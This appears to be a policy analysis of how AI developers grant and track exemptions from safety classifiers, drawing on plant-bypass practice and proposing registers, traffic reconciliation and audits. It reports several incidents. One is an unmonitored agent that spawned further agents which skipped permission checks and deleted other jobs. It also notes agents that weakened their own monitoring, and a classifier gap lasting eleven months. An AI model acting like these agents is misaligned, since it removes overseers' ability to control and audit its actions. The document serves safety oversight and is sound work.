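Most of these programmes serve companies and researchers, but governments also receive exemptions. Axios reported that US government agencies did not yet have access to GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, though OpenAI was discussing it with them. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by late May the company was offering federal agencies early access to its biology model. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to help defend civilian infrastructure against cyberattacks. Governments can now apply to OpenAI for Daybreak through a separate route.

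The US government also helps decide who else receives an exemption by taking part in Anthropic's Specialized Access reviews. This may add expertise that a company lacks, but it also means that one of the bodies best placed to oversee exemptions has helped grant some of them.

Evaluators need exemptions for much the same reason that technicians bypass a trip to test it. If a safeguard blocks every test, nobody can measure what the model can do or how much the safeguard achieves. Anthropic turned off the cybersecurity safeguards when it assessed the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.1. In the earlier work on weapons classifiers, it compared the answers people extracted with those of a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse. But evaluators who test a safeguard's strength need it switched on, as when Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards.

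A developer's own staff may use permissive models for ordinary work as well as for testing. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. They also used the model to check other widely used software, and it found more than 400 flaws in the core of one operating system. This is valuable defensive work, but it also shows how much an insider could do with the same access.

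The terms for staff and contractors are much less visible than those for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish application pages for outsiders, but companies mostly mention internal exemptions only when describing a test or a discovery. A count based on the public programmes would leave out these internal exemptions.

### Published figures and end dates

The public figures are a mixture of plans, limits and rough totals.

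| Programme | Published participant figures | When approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 exemptions from weapons classifiers | None | No published date |
| Mythos Preview | About 40 organisations in April 2026, about 200 in June | No reported date |
| Cyber Verification Program | Caps of 75 and 25 users per organisation, but no total | No fixed date; Anthropic can withdraw access |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | "First participants" | No announced date |
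| Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | "Thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, as an expansion plan | No fixed date; individuals lose access if their account security lapses |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | None | No fixed date; OpenAI can suspend access |
| GPT-Rosalind | None | No fixed date |

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gives the June total for Mythos. This is the most informative of these figures because comparing it with an earlier one shows a roughly fivefold increase in two months. But Anthropic declined to name the new participants, and the total does not show how many people in each organisation could use the model. OpenAI's "thousands" describes the size of an expansion it was just starting, so it does not show how many people had enrolled.

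The clearest difference between the AI exemptions and plant bypasses is that the exemptions have no end date. IEC 61511 requires a time limit for every bypass, but the AI programmes approve a user or an organisation and let the exemption continue until something changes. In this respect, the exemptions resemble permanent modifications, which a plant would send through management of change.

There are good reasons for the difference. A broken transmitter needs a bypass only until someone repairs it, whereas a penetration tester needs permissive answers for as long as the job lasts. Frequent renewals would take time, and reviewers who saw the same applicants every week might soon approve them without much thought. But an exemption can stay in force after the facts behind its approval have changed, such as when staff leave, a company changes owners or a research project finishes.

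Some conditions end an exemption. OpenAI can remove an individual's Daybreak approval if the account no longer has a qualifying hardware security key, and existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet that requirement. Restoring the key does not automatically restore access. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after it found an error in its verification process, and told the people affected to reapply. It did not say how many accounts were involved or how long they had held access.

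Most of the dates in the terms apply to something other than the approval itself. OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, but customers can move to a newer model that their approval covers. Anthropic limits API keys to seven days, but an organisation that replaces its key every week can keep the same exemption for years without anyone having to ask whether the exemption is still needed.

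## What happened when AI safeguards were off and nobody was counting?

For eleven months, about 50,000 people could use Anthropic's models without the classifiers that are meant to block help with biological weapons. None of the programmes for vetted users covered these people. Most were contractors hired by outside vendors to talk to the models and rate their answers, work that developers use as training data. As far as anyone has disclosed, this was an unregistered exemption, meaning that a safeguard was off for some traffic and no register of exemptions recorded it.

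Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of catastrophic risks. Most of the details here come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

### One flag turned off two safeguards

The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and ended in April 2026. A software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use caused it. On the human feedback platforms, the setting stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. It also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. Platform users generated about 133 million exchanges over the eleven months.

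A single setting removed both blocking and later review, which protect against the same misuse. In a plant, this would be a concurrent bypass. To guard against this, IEC 61511 requires alarms to keep working during a bypass. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at software engineers, recommends the same separation for AI systems, so that logging stays on when blocking is turned off.

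The fault was harder to notice because the classifiers had never worked on these platforms, so the number of blocked messages was zero from the first day. If someone had turned the classifiers off halfway through the year, the number would have dropped to zero and a member of staff might have asked why. A plant normally tests a new safety function before relying on it, and one dangerous test question on the feedback platforms would have revealed the problem in May 2025.

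### Who had access

Anthropic vetted customers by hand before exempting them from its weapons classifiers. It left vendors to vet contractors, and many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less sophisticated of Anthropic's two categories of weapons threat, in which individuals or small groups with limited resources try to obtain known chemical or biological weapons.

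The vast majority of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. An attacker in that job could have asked about weapons repeatedly without arousing suspicion.

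### The stolen API key

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. The discovery may be connected to another incident on the same platforms that also came to light in April 2026. After an outside tip, Anthropic established that a few people working for data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key through a flaw in a platform and used it to reach models that their work did not involve. Investigating the key could have led staff to the flag, but this is only a guess based on the timing.

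The contractors' route to the models stayed open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Nobody took the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or reached customer data.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. The blogger agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, and worries more that someone used the model's answers to train a competing model.

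Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But the exposure lasted two weeks, almost all of it before Anthropic knew there was a problem, so even a ten-minute response would have reduced it by less than half a per cent.

### Searching 133 million exchanges

The classifiers had left no record, so Anthropic had to search the conversations themselves. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message a person had sent on the platforms during the gap and flag harmful biological content. This was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. For a customer on zero data retention, there would have been no transcripts to search after a similar gap.

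The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff then read some of them.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read. They did find what Anthropic calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, in which the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon.

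Staff were thorough in reading all 62 transcripts, the natural place to look for an attacker with an ordinary rating job. But they read only 8 per cent of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming, which Anthropic itself named as a job that would have given an attacker enough access. If one of those 378 came from a real attacker, there was a 92 per cent chance that nobody read it.

Reading more of them might not have settled the matter, because a red-teamer's questions are supposed to look like an attacker's. Anthropic would have needed other information, such as whether the questions matched the person's assigned exercise. Plant operators have the same problem with a level transmitter that reads too high.

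### Was real harm very unlikely?

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It cites the results of the search and the fact that most of the conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the disclosure, the company reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

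The search is good evidence against widespread misuse. Suppose it flags nine out of ten dangerous transcripts. If five contractors with ordinary rating jobs had each left one such transcript, the search would have a one in 100,000 chance of missing all five. A single attempt is much harder to rule out, since the search would miss it one time in ten.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether nine in ten is realistic, and the company's later experience suggests some caution. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after replying. Since June 2026, the technique has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The paper does not link this misuse to the contractors, but the discovery shows that a search with one method can find nothing even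 when misuse has occurred.

The conversations were short, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. The platforms averaged about 2,660 exchanges per person, or roughly eight a day for eleven months, so a contractor could have used the models for weeks through many short conversations. Anthropic makes a similar point when it argues for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. As the cybersecurity blogger explains, the steps of a weapons project may each look harmless and become suspicious only when viewed together. Anthropic published counts of suspicious transcripts, not suspicious people, so its results do not show whether the search would have caught a contractor who spread questions over many conversations.

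thezvi questions whether an attacker needs weeks at all. Someone who already has most of the necessary skills might be stuck on one or two problems, and a single good answer could then make a large difference. The objection applies mainly to people with some expertise. A novice would probably face so many obstacles that Anthropic's argument about sustained help still holds.

The expected number of attackers among the contractors matters more than any of this. If one person in 10,000 wanted help with a weapon, a group of 50,000 would contain five. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of even one would be about 5 per cent. The true rate is unknown, though it is not zero among Claude's users as a whole. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in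 ways that could support weapons development.

Contractors were probably less likely than the general public to be attackers. They had to be hired by a vendor that knew who they were, and they had no obvious way of knowing in advance that the classifiers were off. The flag would not have affected refusal training, so models with that training would still have declined some requests. For these reasons, it is reasonable to judge it "very unlikely" that anyone came close to building a weapon, but much less safe to say the same about whether anyone tried.

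These conclusions have had little outside checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, covers a different section and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an external review of the whole report, had not asked for one.

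### Correcting February's rating

Anthropic had published its first assessment, the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, nine months into the gap. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and listed the manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the protections. Anthropic had presumably vetted the customers it chose to exempt, but tens of thousands of people it had not vetted were also using the models without the classifiers.

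The August edition explains that February's assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. Separately, the August edition raised its rating of the current risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The size of the correction is hard to estimate. thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so moving from one to the next could mean the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. Plant operators who found that a trip had been off for nine months could recalculate the expected accident rate, because they would have an estimate of how often the trip was needed. Anthropic has no comparable figure for how often someone on a feedback platform would ask for help with a weapon.

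The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a sensible conclusion, because a gap that lasts eleven months is evidence of how quickly the company finds such gaps. Suppose a new one opens once a year on average and each takes eleven months to find. The company would then have an average of about 0.9 undiscovered gaps at any moment. Finding each one within a week would reduce this to about 0.02, even if staff made just as many mistakes.

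Anthropic says it published these failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problems. In August, The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival about its own safeguards. Other developers may have better controls, or they may not have looked for such failures or may not have published what they found.

### Agents outside monitoring

In another incident in the August edition, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended job on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI, which was also exempt from its automated monitoring. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that could skip the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored.

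Staff discovered that these agents were skipping the checks when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

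The missing safeguard made this incident harder to notice and to explain afterwards. If the agent had copied something instead of deleting it, people might never have known. The classifier gap had the same problems, and because logs were lacking, Anthropic had to reconstruct eleven months of traffic with a different model.

AI agents may create some exemptions themselves, without a human decision. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two recent cases in which its agents weakened their own safety monitoring. A record of staff-approved exemptions would not include these changes.

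### What a count would have shown

If Anthropic had kept a register of every exemption in force and reported the total each month, the total would not have included the gap unless someone had entered the flag. Without that entry, managers would have seen the same number in May 2025, when the gap opened, and in April 2026, when it closed. The register would also have missed the contractors with the stolen key, since they were not among the 40 or so organisations with approved access to Mythos Preview.

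The flag had an intended use, so a careful company might have registered it. The entry would probably have said that the classifiers were off for internal work, and it would have counted as one exemption whether the flag covered a few dozen researchers or 50,000 contractors. The count would have looked reassuringly stable, and a reviewer who checked the approval would have found a legitimate reason for the exemption.

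Counting bypass hours, as plants do, would have helped only slightly. Eleven months is about 8,000 hours, which would stand out in a list of temporary exemptions. But the approved exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers have no published end date, so a single researcher's account could have built up just as many hours. The number of exchanges would have distinguished the two cases immediately. Reporting that number would have required someone to measure the traffic the flag actually affected, rather than the traffic the approval described.

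Comparing the platforms' traffic with the classifiers' records would have revealed the missing checks. The 133 million exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day. If the classifiers normally leave a record each time they check an exchange, the comparison on the first full day would have shown hundreds of thousands of exchanges and no checks. Nobody would have needed to know that the flag existed or to suspect any of the contractors.

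The comparison is less decisive if the classifiers record only the exchanges they flag, because a day without flags could mean that nobody asked a dangerous question. But the later search flagged 1,197 transcripts, or between three and four a day on average. If the original classifiers had flagged transcripts at a similar rate, they would have produced about 25 flags in the first week. Red-teaming tends to come in bursts, so one week without flags might not have proved much. Two or three months without any, on platforms where people were deliberately asking harmful questions, would have been very hard to explain.

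Such a comparison works only for traffic that someone thinks to include. Anthropic left the feedback platforms out of its February assessment. If it had also left them out of the comparison, every exchange it examined could have had a matching record while the gap stayed open. The comparison would also have missed the employee's agents, because Anthropic had no log of their activity. Finding them would have required another source of evidence, such as the cluster's list of running jobs.

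## How could an AI developer count its exemptions, and who could check the count?

Anthropic's classifier gap involved one software flag, about 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges. A developer counting exemptions could therefore have recorded it as one exemption, 50,000 or 133 million. The right unit depends on what the count is for.

### Choosing a unit

Flags are useful to engineers, who can find and fix each one. But they are a poor guide to exposure, because one flag can cover a single researcher or a whole platform.

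The number of people matters most when an attacker needs a long time with the model, as Anthropic expects weapons projects to require. Ten thousand people asking one question each are more likely to include an attacker than ten people asking a thousand questions each, although both groups produce 10,000 exchanges. In cybersecurity, the number of exchanges matters more because one person with automated tools can attack many targets.

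Exchanges are also easier to count than people, because the machines that run the model can count them without anyone having to declare an exemption. People may share accounts, and a company's app may serve thousands of customers through one API key, so a count of people is often an estimate.

Agents complicate the definition of an exchange. If a user tells an agent to find the flaws in a program, the agent may call the model hundreds of times before it reports back. If the developer counted this as one exchange while its classifier scored every call, the two totals would never match. The simplest solution is to count each call as one exchange everywhere.

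### What goes into the register

An exemption register lists every exemption in force, with its scope, owner, reason, start date and end date. To produce useful figures, it also needs to record the safeguards affected, a review date and the number of people the approver expected to use the exemption.

The register should also record the model's configuration, because Anthropic, for example, offers the same model as both Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards.

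The register should cover staff, evaluators and governments as well as customers. Classifier changes that apply to every user, and filter settings that any customer can change, belong in separate records.

A developer could go further by having the software that serves the model skip the classifier only if a request carried the number of a current register entry. Like a plant's "Bypass Enable" key, this would prevent someone from turning the safeguard off just by changing a flag. Owners would need a warning before an entry expired, because expiry could interrupt legitimate work. The control would not cover any route to the model that did not pass through that software.

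### An invented month

Suppose a developer exempts three groups from its weapons classifier during a 30-day month.

| Exempt group | Accounts | People | Days in force | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology research organisations | 40 | 600 | 30 | 0.9 million |
| Outside evaluators | 10 | 50 | 12 | 0.6 million |
| The developer's own staff | 5 | 350 | 30 | 1.5 million |
| Total | 55 | 1,000 | | 3.0 million |

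The developer serves 1 billion exchanges in total. Six of the exemptions are past their review dates, and 90 people at the biology organisations also have zero data retention. The developer can calculate six measures from the register and the traffic records.

| Measure | Definition | This month | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt accounts | Accounts with a safeguard off or loosened at any time in the month | 55 | How many people use each account |
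| Exempt users | People who can use those accounts | 1,000 | Heavy use by automated tools |
| Exempt share of traffic | Exempt exchanges as a fraction of all exchanges | 0.3% | What people asked for |
| Exemption-days | Days each exemption was in force, added up | 1,470 | How much anyone used it |
| Overdue reviews | Exemptions still in force after their review date | 6 | Reviews that staff did carelessly |
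| Users exempt from several safeguards | People with two or more safeguards off against the same misuse | 90 | Safeguards that have failed without anyone knowing |

The developer's own staff hold 9 per cent of the accounts and 10 per cent of the exemption-days, but produce half of the exempt traffic. A count based on accounts would direct most of the scrutiny at outside scientists.

Exemption-days are less informative than bypass hours are at a plant, because most AI exemptions have no end date. Each one adds 30 days every month, so the total mostly reflects the number of exempt accounts. The measure would be more useful if developers approved exemptions for fixed periods. Counting overdue reviews has a similar weakness, because a programme that sets no review dates would never have any overdue.

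### Finding traffic that nobody can explain

All of these measures depend on someone having registered the exemption. To find unregistered exemptions, the developer can start with its total traffic and subtract everything it can account for. Suppose the classifier should have scored every exchange in the invented month except those under registered exemptions.

| Traffic | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Served by the model | 1,000 million |
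| Scored by the classifier | 985 million |
| Not scored, under a registered exemption | 3 million |
| Unexplained | 12 million |

A manager who relied on the register would believe that 0.3 per cent of traffic had gone unscored, when the true figure was 1.5 per cent.

To find the cause, staff would sort the 12 million exchanges by platform, account, model and software setting. They might trace 7 million to a classifier outage of about five hours and 3 million to an old model too weak to need the classifier. The last 2 million might all carry the same flag and come from a platform that nobody had listed. Staff would need to fix the outage and add the old model to the register. The unlisted platform is the most worrying, because it could have stayed unprotected for months.

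Anthropic's gap averaged about 12 million exchanges a month, the same as the remainder in this example. If a company served 10 billion exchanges a month, a gap of that size would be only 0.12 per cent of its traffic, and a manager might dismiss it as a recording error. The developer should therefore calculate the unscored share for each platform separately. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, it would have been 100 per cent.

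Subtracting totals can also give the wrong answer. A developer might sensibly have the classifier keep scoring exempt traffic without blocking it, to preserve a record. The 985 million would then already include the 3 million exempt exchanges, and the true remainder would be 15 million. Or a network error might make the classifier score 5 million exchanges twice, which would hide a gap of 5 million. Giving each exchange an identifier and matching the records one by one avoids both errors.

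Even perfect matching would miss a flag that turned off blocking but left scoring on, because every exchange would still have a score. The developer also needs to compare the exchanges that exceeded the classifier's threshold with those that the system blocked. If 4,000 exchanges exceeded the threshold, the system blocked 3,900, and registered exemptions explain 60 of the rest, staff should investigate the remaining 40.

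### What the developer has to log

The traffic total has to come from records that the safeguard software does not control, such as bills or logs from the chips that run the models. If one flag could remove exchanges from both the classifier's log and the traffic total, the difference between the two would be zero and those exemptions would not be counted. Unlogged use would also be missing from both.

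Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state, which thezvi quotes from the August risk report. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Comparing the monitoring records with chip logs would show how much internal agent use is monitored.

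An inventory of products is a weaker starting point because it includes only the platforms that someone thinks to list, so it can miss a platform that is using chips. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic planned to list its deployed models across product surfaces and assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls and monitoring on each. It also planned to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across them. The gap on the feedback platforms still opened that month.

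A developer could make the comparison without storing prompts or answers, so it could include customers with zero data retention. It could also include outside evaluators, since Anthropic (2026), in a summary of its voluntary commitments, says external evaluations use zero-retention settings when eligible. Each record needs only an identifier, the time, the account, the platform, the model configuration, the settings and the classifier's result. At 200 bytes per exchange, records for the invented month would take up 200 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

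If the comparison reveals a gap, however, staff will want to read what people asked. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that Anthropic retains exchanges with Mythos-class models, even for customers who had negotiated zero retention, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. Some organisations are exempt from the retention rule.

With a 30-day limit, a monthly comparison could come too late. If staff finished it ten days after the end of the month, the text from the first ten days would already be gone. A daily comparison would leave nearly all of the 30 days for an investigation.

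### Weighting exemptions by danger

Some exemptions matter far more than others. On OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, loosening the filters raised the model's completion rate by 0.5 percentage points, while switching to a more permissive model raised it by 93.5 points. By this test, one exchange with the permissive model should count as much as 187 exchanges with loosened filters.

Suppose a developer's cybersecurity exemptions cover 3 million exchanges, of which 100,000 use the permissive model and the rest have only loosened filters. The permissive model accounts for about 3 per cent of an unweighted count of exchanges but about 87 per cent of the weighted total.

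The factor of 187 comes from a single test, and everyday requests might give a much smaller factor. It also doesn't reflect who is asking. To estimate harm, a developer would need to know what share of exempt exchanges came from malicious people, which nobody knows. Weights can help a developer decide which exemptions to review first, but the developer can't use them to estimate the number of attacks from a count.

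A developer could also weight exemptions by the model's capabilities. A since-replaced version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them, and the higher one if it could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic required its stronger safeguards for models at or above the lower threshold, so an exemption on a model below it would deserve little or no weight.

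One drawback of tying the weights to a company's thresholds is that the company can change the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. thezvi expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If a threshold changes, the weighted count could fall even though nobody has restored a safeguard. Publishing the unweighted figures too, and recalculating earlier months with the new weights, would make such a change visible.

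### Setting an expected level in advance

Plants can compare their bypass hours with the failure rates and repair times their designers assumed. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, but they can ask each applicant for an exemption to estimate how much they will use it.

Suppose the exchanges predicted in the applications for the invented month were 0.8 million from the biology organisations, 0.5 million from the evaluators and 1.0 million from staff. The actual total of 3.0 million is 30 per cent above the predicted 2.3 million, and staff account for most of the difference. There may be a good reason, such as an extra round of testing, but someone has to explain the excess. Without a prediction for comparison, the developer would probably have thought 3.0 million was normal.

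Unexplained traffic should be close to zero. A developer might allow for one hour of classifier outages a month, or about 1.4 million exchanges in this example. The unexplained traffic is more than eight times that.

### Anthropic's estimate of unprotected time

Anthropic came close to setting an expected level in 2025. Its safeguards report focuses on "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. If they were available far more often, the company thought it would very likely notice and consider costly remedies. This resembles the tolerances that HSE recommends for plants, although Anthropic did not specify how many days would be too many.

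In a footnote, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to broken safeguards. If the output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful questions as a result, Anthropic will treat the period as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" one when universal jailbreaks are available. An outage in which the model returns an error does not count, because nobody gets an answer. Plant engineers apply the same principle by choosing a shut-off valve that closes if it loses power.

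Anthropic's ranking makes sense for an attacker who knows about the outage, because jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse and a classifier outage does not. But an attacker may not know that the classifier is down, whereas anyone can search the internet for a published jailbreak. A short, unannounced outage could therefore be less dangerous than a jailbreak that is public for the same length of time.

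A developer could add outages, gaps and exemptions together by converting each to hours with the classifier off for everyone. The 15 million unscored exchanges in the invented month are 1.5 per cent of traffic, equivalent to 10.8 hours. This compares favourably with the 10 to 20 per cent of days on which Anthropic was prepared to see public jailbreaks.

However, the average doesn't show how long any one person went without the safeguard. A five-hour outage is little help to an attacker who needs weeks of guidance, but people on the unlisted platform had no classifier for the entire month. A developer should therefore also report the longest unbroken period for which any user went without the safeguard and had no exemption. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, that period could have been as long as eleven months. Similarly, a jailbreak that worked for five weeks in a row would be far more useful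 to such an attacker than one that worked on 35 separate days, though both come to about one day in ten over a year.

### What developers publish now

No AI developer seems to publish any of these measures regularly. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives other safety totals for January to June 2026, including 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans that the company overturned. It also gives a total of 15,079 reports sent to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases. It gives no figure for exempt accounts, although the same page could easily include one. The company's summary of its voluntary commitments comes closer. It gives the number of organisations that received Mythos Preview, but not the number of users or the share of traffic.

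Anthropic has shown that it can publish a failure as a share of the total. Passages of its August risk report, quoted by thezvi, describe a training fault that exposed models' written reasoning to the process that graded them. Grading this reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. The fault affected an estimated 0.2 to 5.1 per cent of training episodes, depending on the model. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of the fault, then found more. A developer's first figure for unexplained traffic would probably also be too low, because some sources would not yet have been found.

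### What the rules require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. They must also give the state reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require any of these documents to include a count of exemptions, though the summaries on internal use would be a natural place to report the number held by staff.

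A gap like Anthropic's would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition centres on deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm that has occurred, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, so a company that chose to publish an exemption count would have a legal reason to make sure it was accurate.

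The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for developers whose models could pose systemic risks. Developers that sign it must describe their safeguards in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. The code does not require developers to report how many vetted users are exempt from the filters. The Commission could ask for this number under the EU's AI Act, which lets it request information from developers.

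The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies that signed on 29 September 2026 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX). The commitments are voluntary and originally had no dates.

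*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

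None of these commitments mentions exemptions, and the auditors have no deadline. Still, a rule requiring each company to account for all traffic without a classifier score would fit well among the minimum standards, and an auditor could test whether the company had followed it.

Critics doubt that the accord will bring much outside scrutiny. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question matters for an exemption count because an auditor who accepted the company's register as complete would find nothing wrong in the invented month.

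### How an outsider could check the count

An auditor could draw exchanges at random from the chip or billing logs and trace each one to a classifier score or a register entry. In the invented month, 1.2 per cent of exchanges had neither, so a sample of 300 would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. The unlisted platform produced 0.2 per cent of the traffic, so the auditor would need about 1,500 exchanges for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A program can do most of the matching, so the check would take little work for anyone with access to the logs.

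Some outside reviewers already see unpublished material and can disagree with a developer in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public information and concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. To check an exemption count, reviewers would need raw logs as well as documents, because a developer's report might leave out a whole platform, as the February report did.

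Anthropic has also tried using its own model as a reviewer. The Next Web reports that the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes and included the criticism that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A model could match traffic records far faster than a person, but an auditor would still have to confirm that the developer had supplied all the records.

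Politicians have less access. In a follow-up letter, Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic in its test environments before 23 July 2026, and brought up network logs. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. If developers published a standard set of figures, outsiders would not have to guess which records to ask about.

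### What could stay confidential

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. With a list of exempt organisations, thieves would know whose API keys to steal. Attackers could use live figures for each platform to find where the classifier was off. Total traffic is commercially sensitive, and if a category contained only one government agency, even a count could reveal a customer.

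In its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacts text that might directly increase the risk of misuse, or that might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify the disclosure. The company asks internal and external reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. SB 53 also allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

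Most of the proposed totals would pass Anthropic's test. Knowing that about 1,000 people are exempt does not help an attacker find one of them, and percentages do not reveal how much traffic a company has. The company could share the more sensitive details only with an auditor or regulator.

| Figure | What the public could see | What an auditor could see |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt accounts and users | Rounded totals each quarter | Names, reasons and approvers |
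| Exempt share of traffic | A percentage | Exchanges by platform and model |
| Overdue reviews | A percentage of all exemptions | Each overdue entry and its owner |
| Users exempt from several safeguards | A rounded total | Which safeguards are off for whom |
| Unexplained traffic | A percentage, once the gaps are closed | Daily figures and their causes |
| Longest unprotected period | A number of days, once the gap is closed | The platform and setting involved |

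Waiting to publish a figure until a gap is closed protects users, but it could give a developer an excuse to publish nothing. A fixed deadline, such as three months, would limit this. If a gap were still open by then, the developer could ask the auditor to approve a longer delay for that figure alone.

A developer that published its unexplained traffic first would also look more careless than rivals that had never measured theirs. Anthropic took a similar risk when it disclosed the feedback gap. The six signatories of the accord could reduce this disadvantage by adopting the same definitions and publishing their first figures on the same day.

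## When does a rising number of exemptions mean rising risk?

Suppose a developer's annual count of exempt users, which it publishes, doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. If bypass hours doubled at a plant, managers could check the log to see whether the cause was failing instruments, slow repairs or extra testing. An AI developer's register is less likely to contain the explanation. The developer may have relaxed its vetting, or made its classifier so strict that more honest people needed exemptions.

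### Exemptions accumulate

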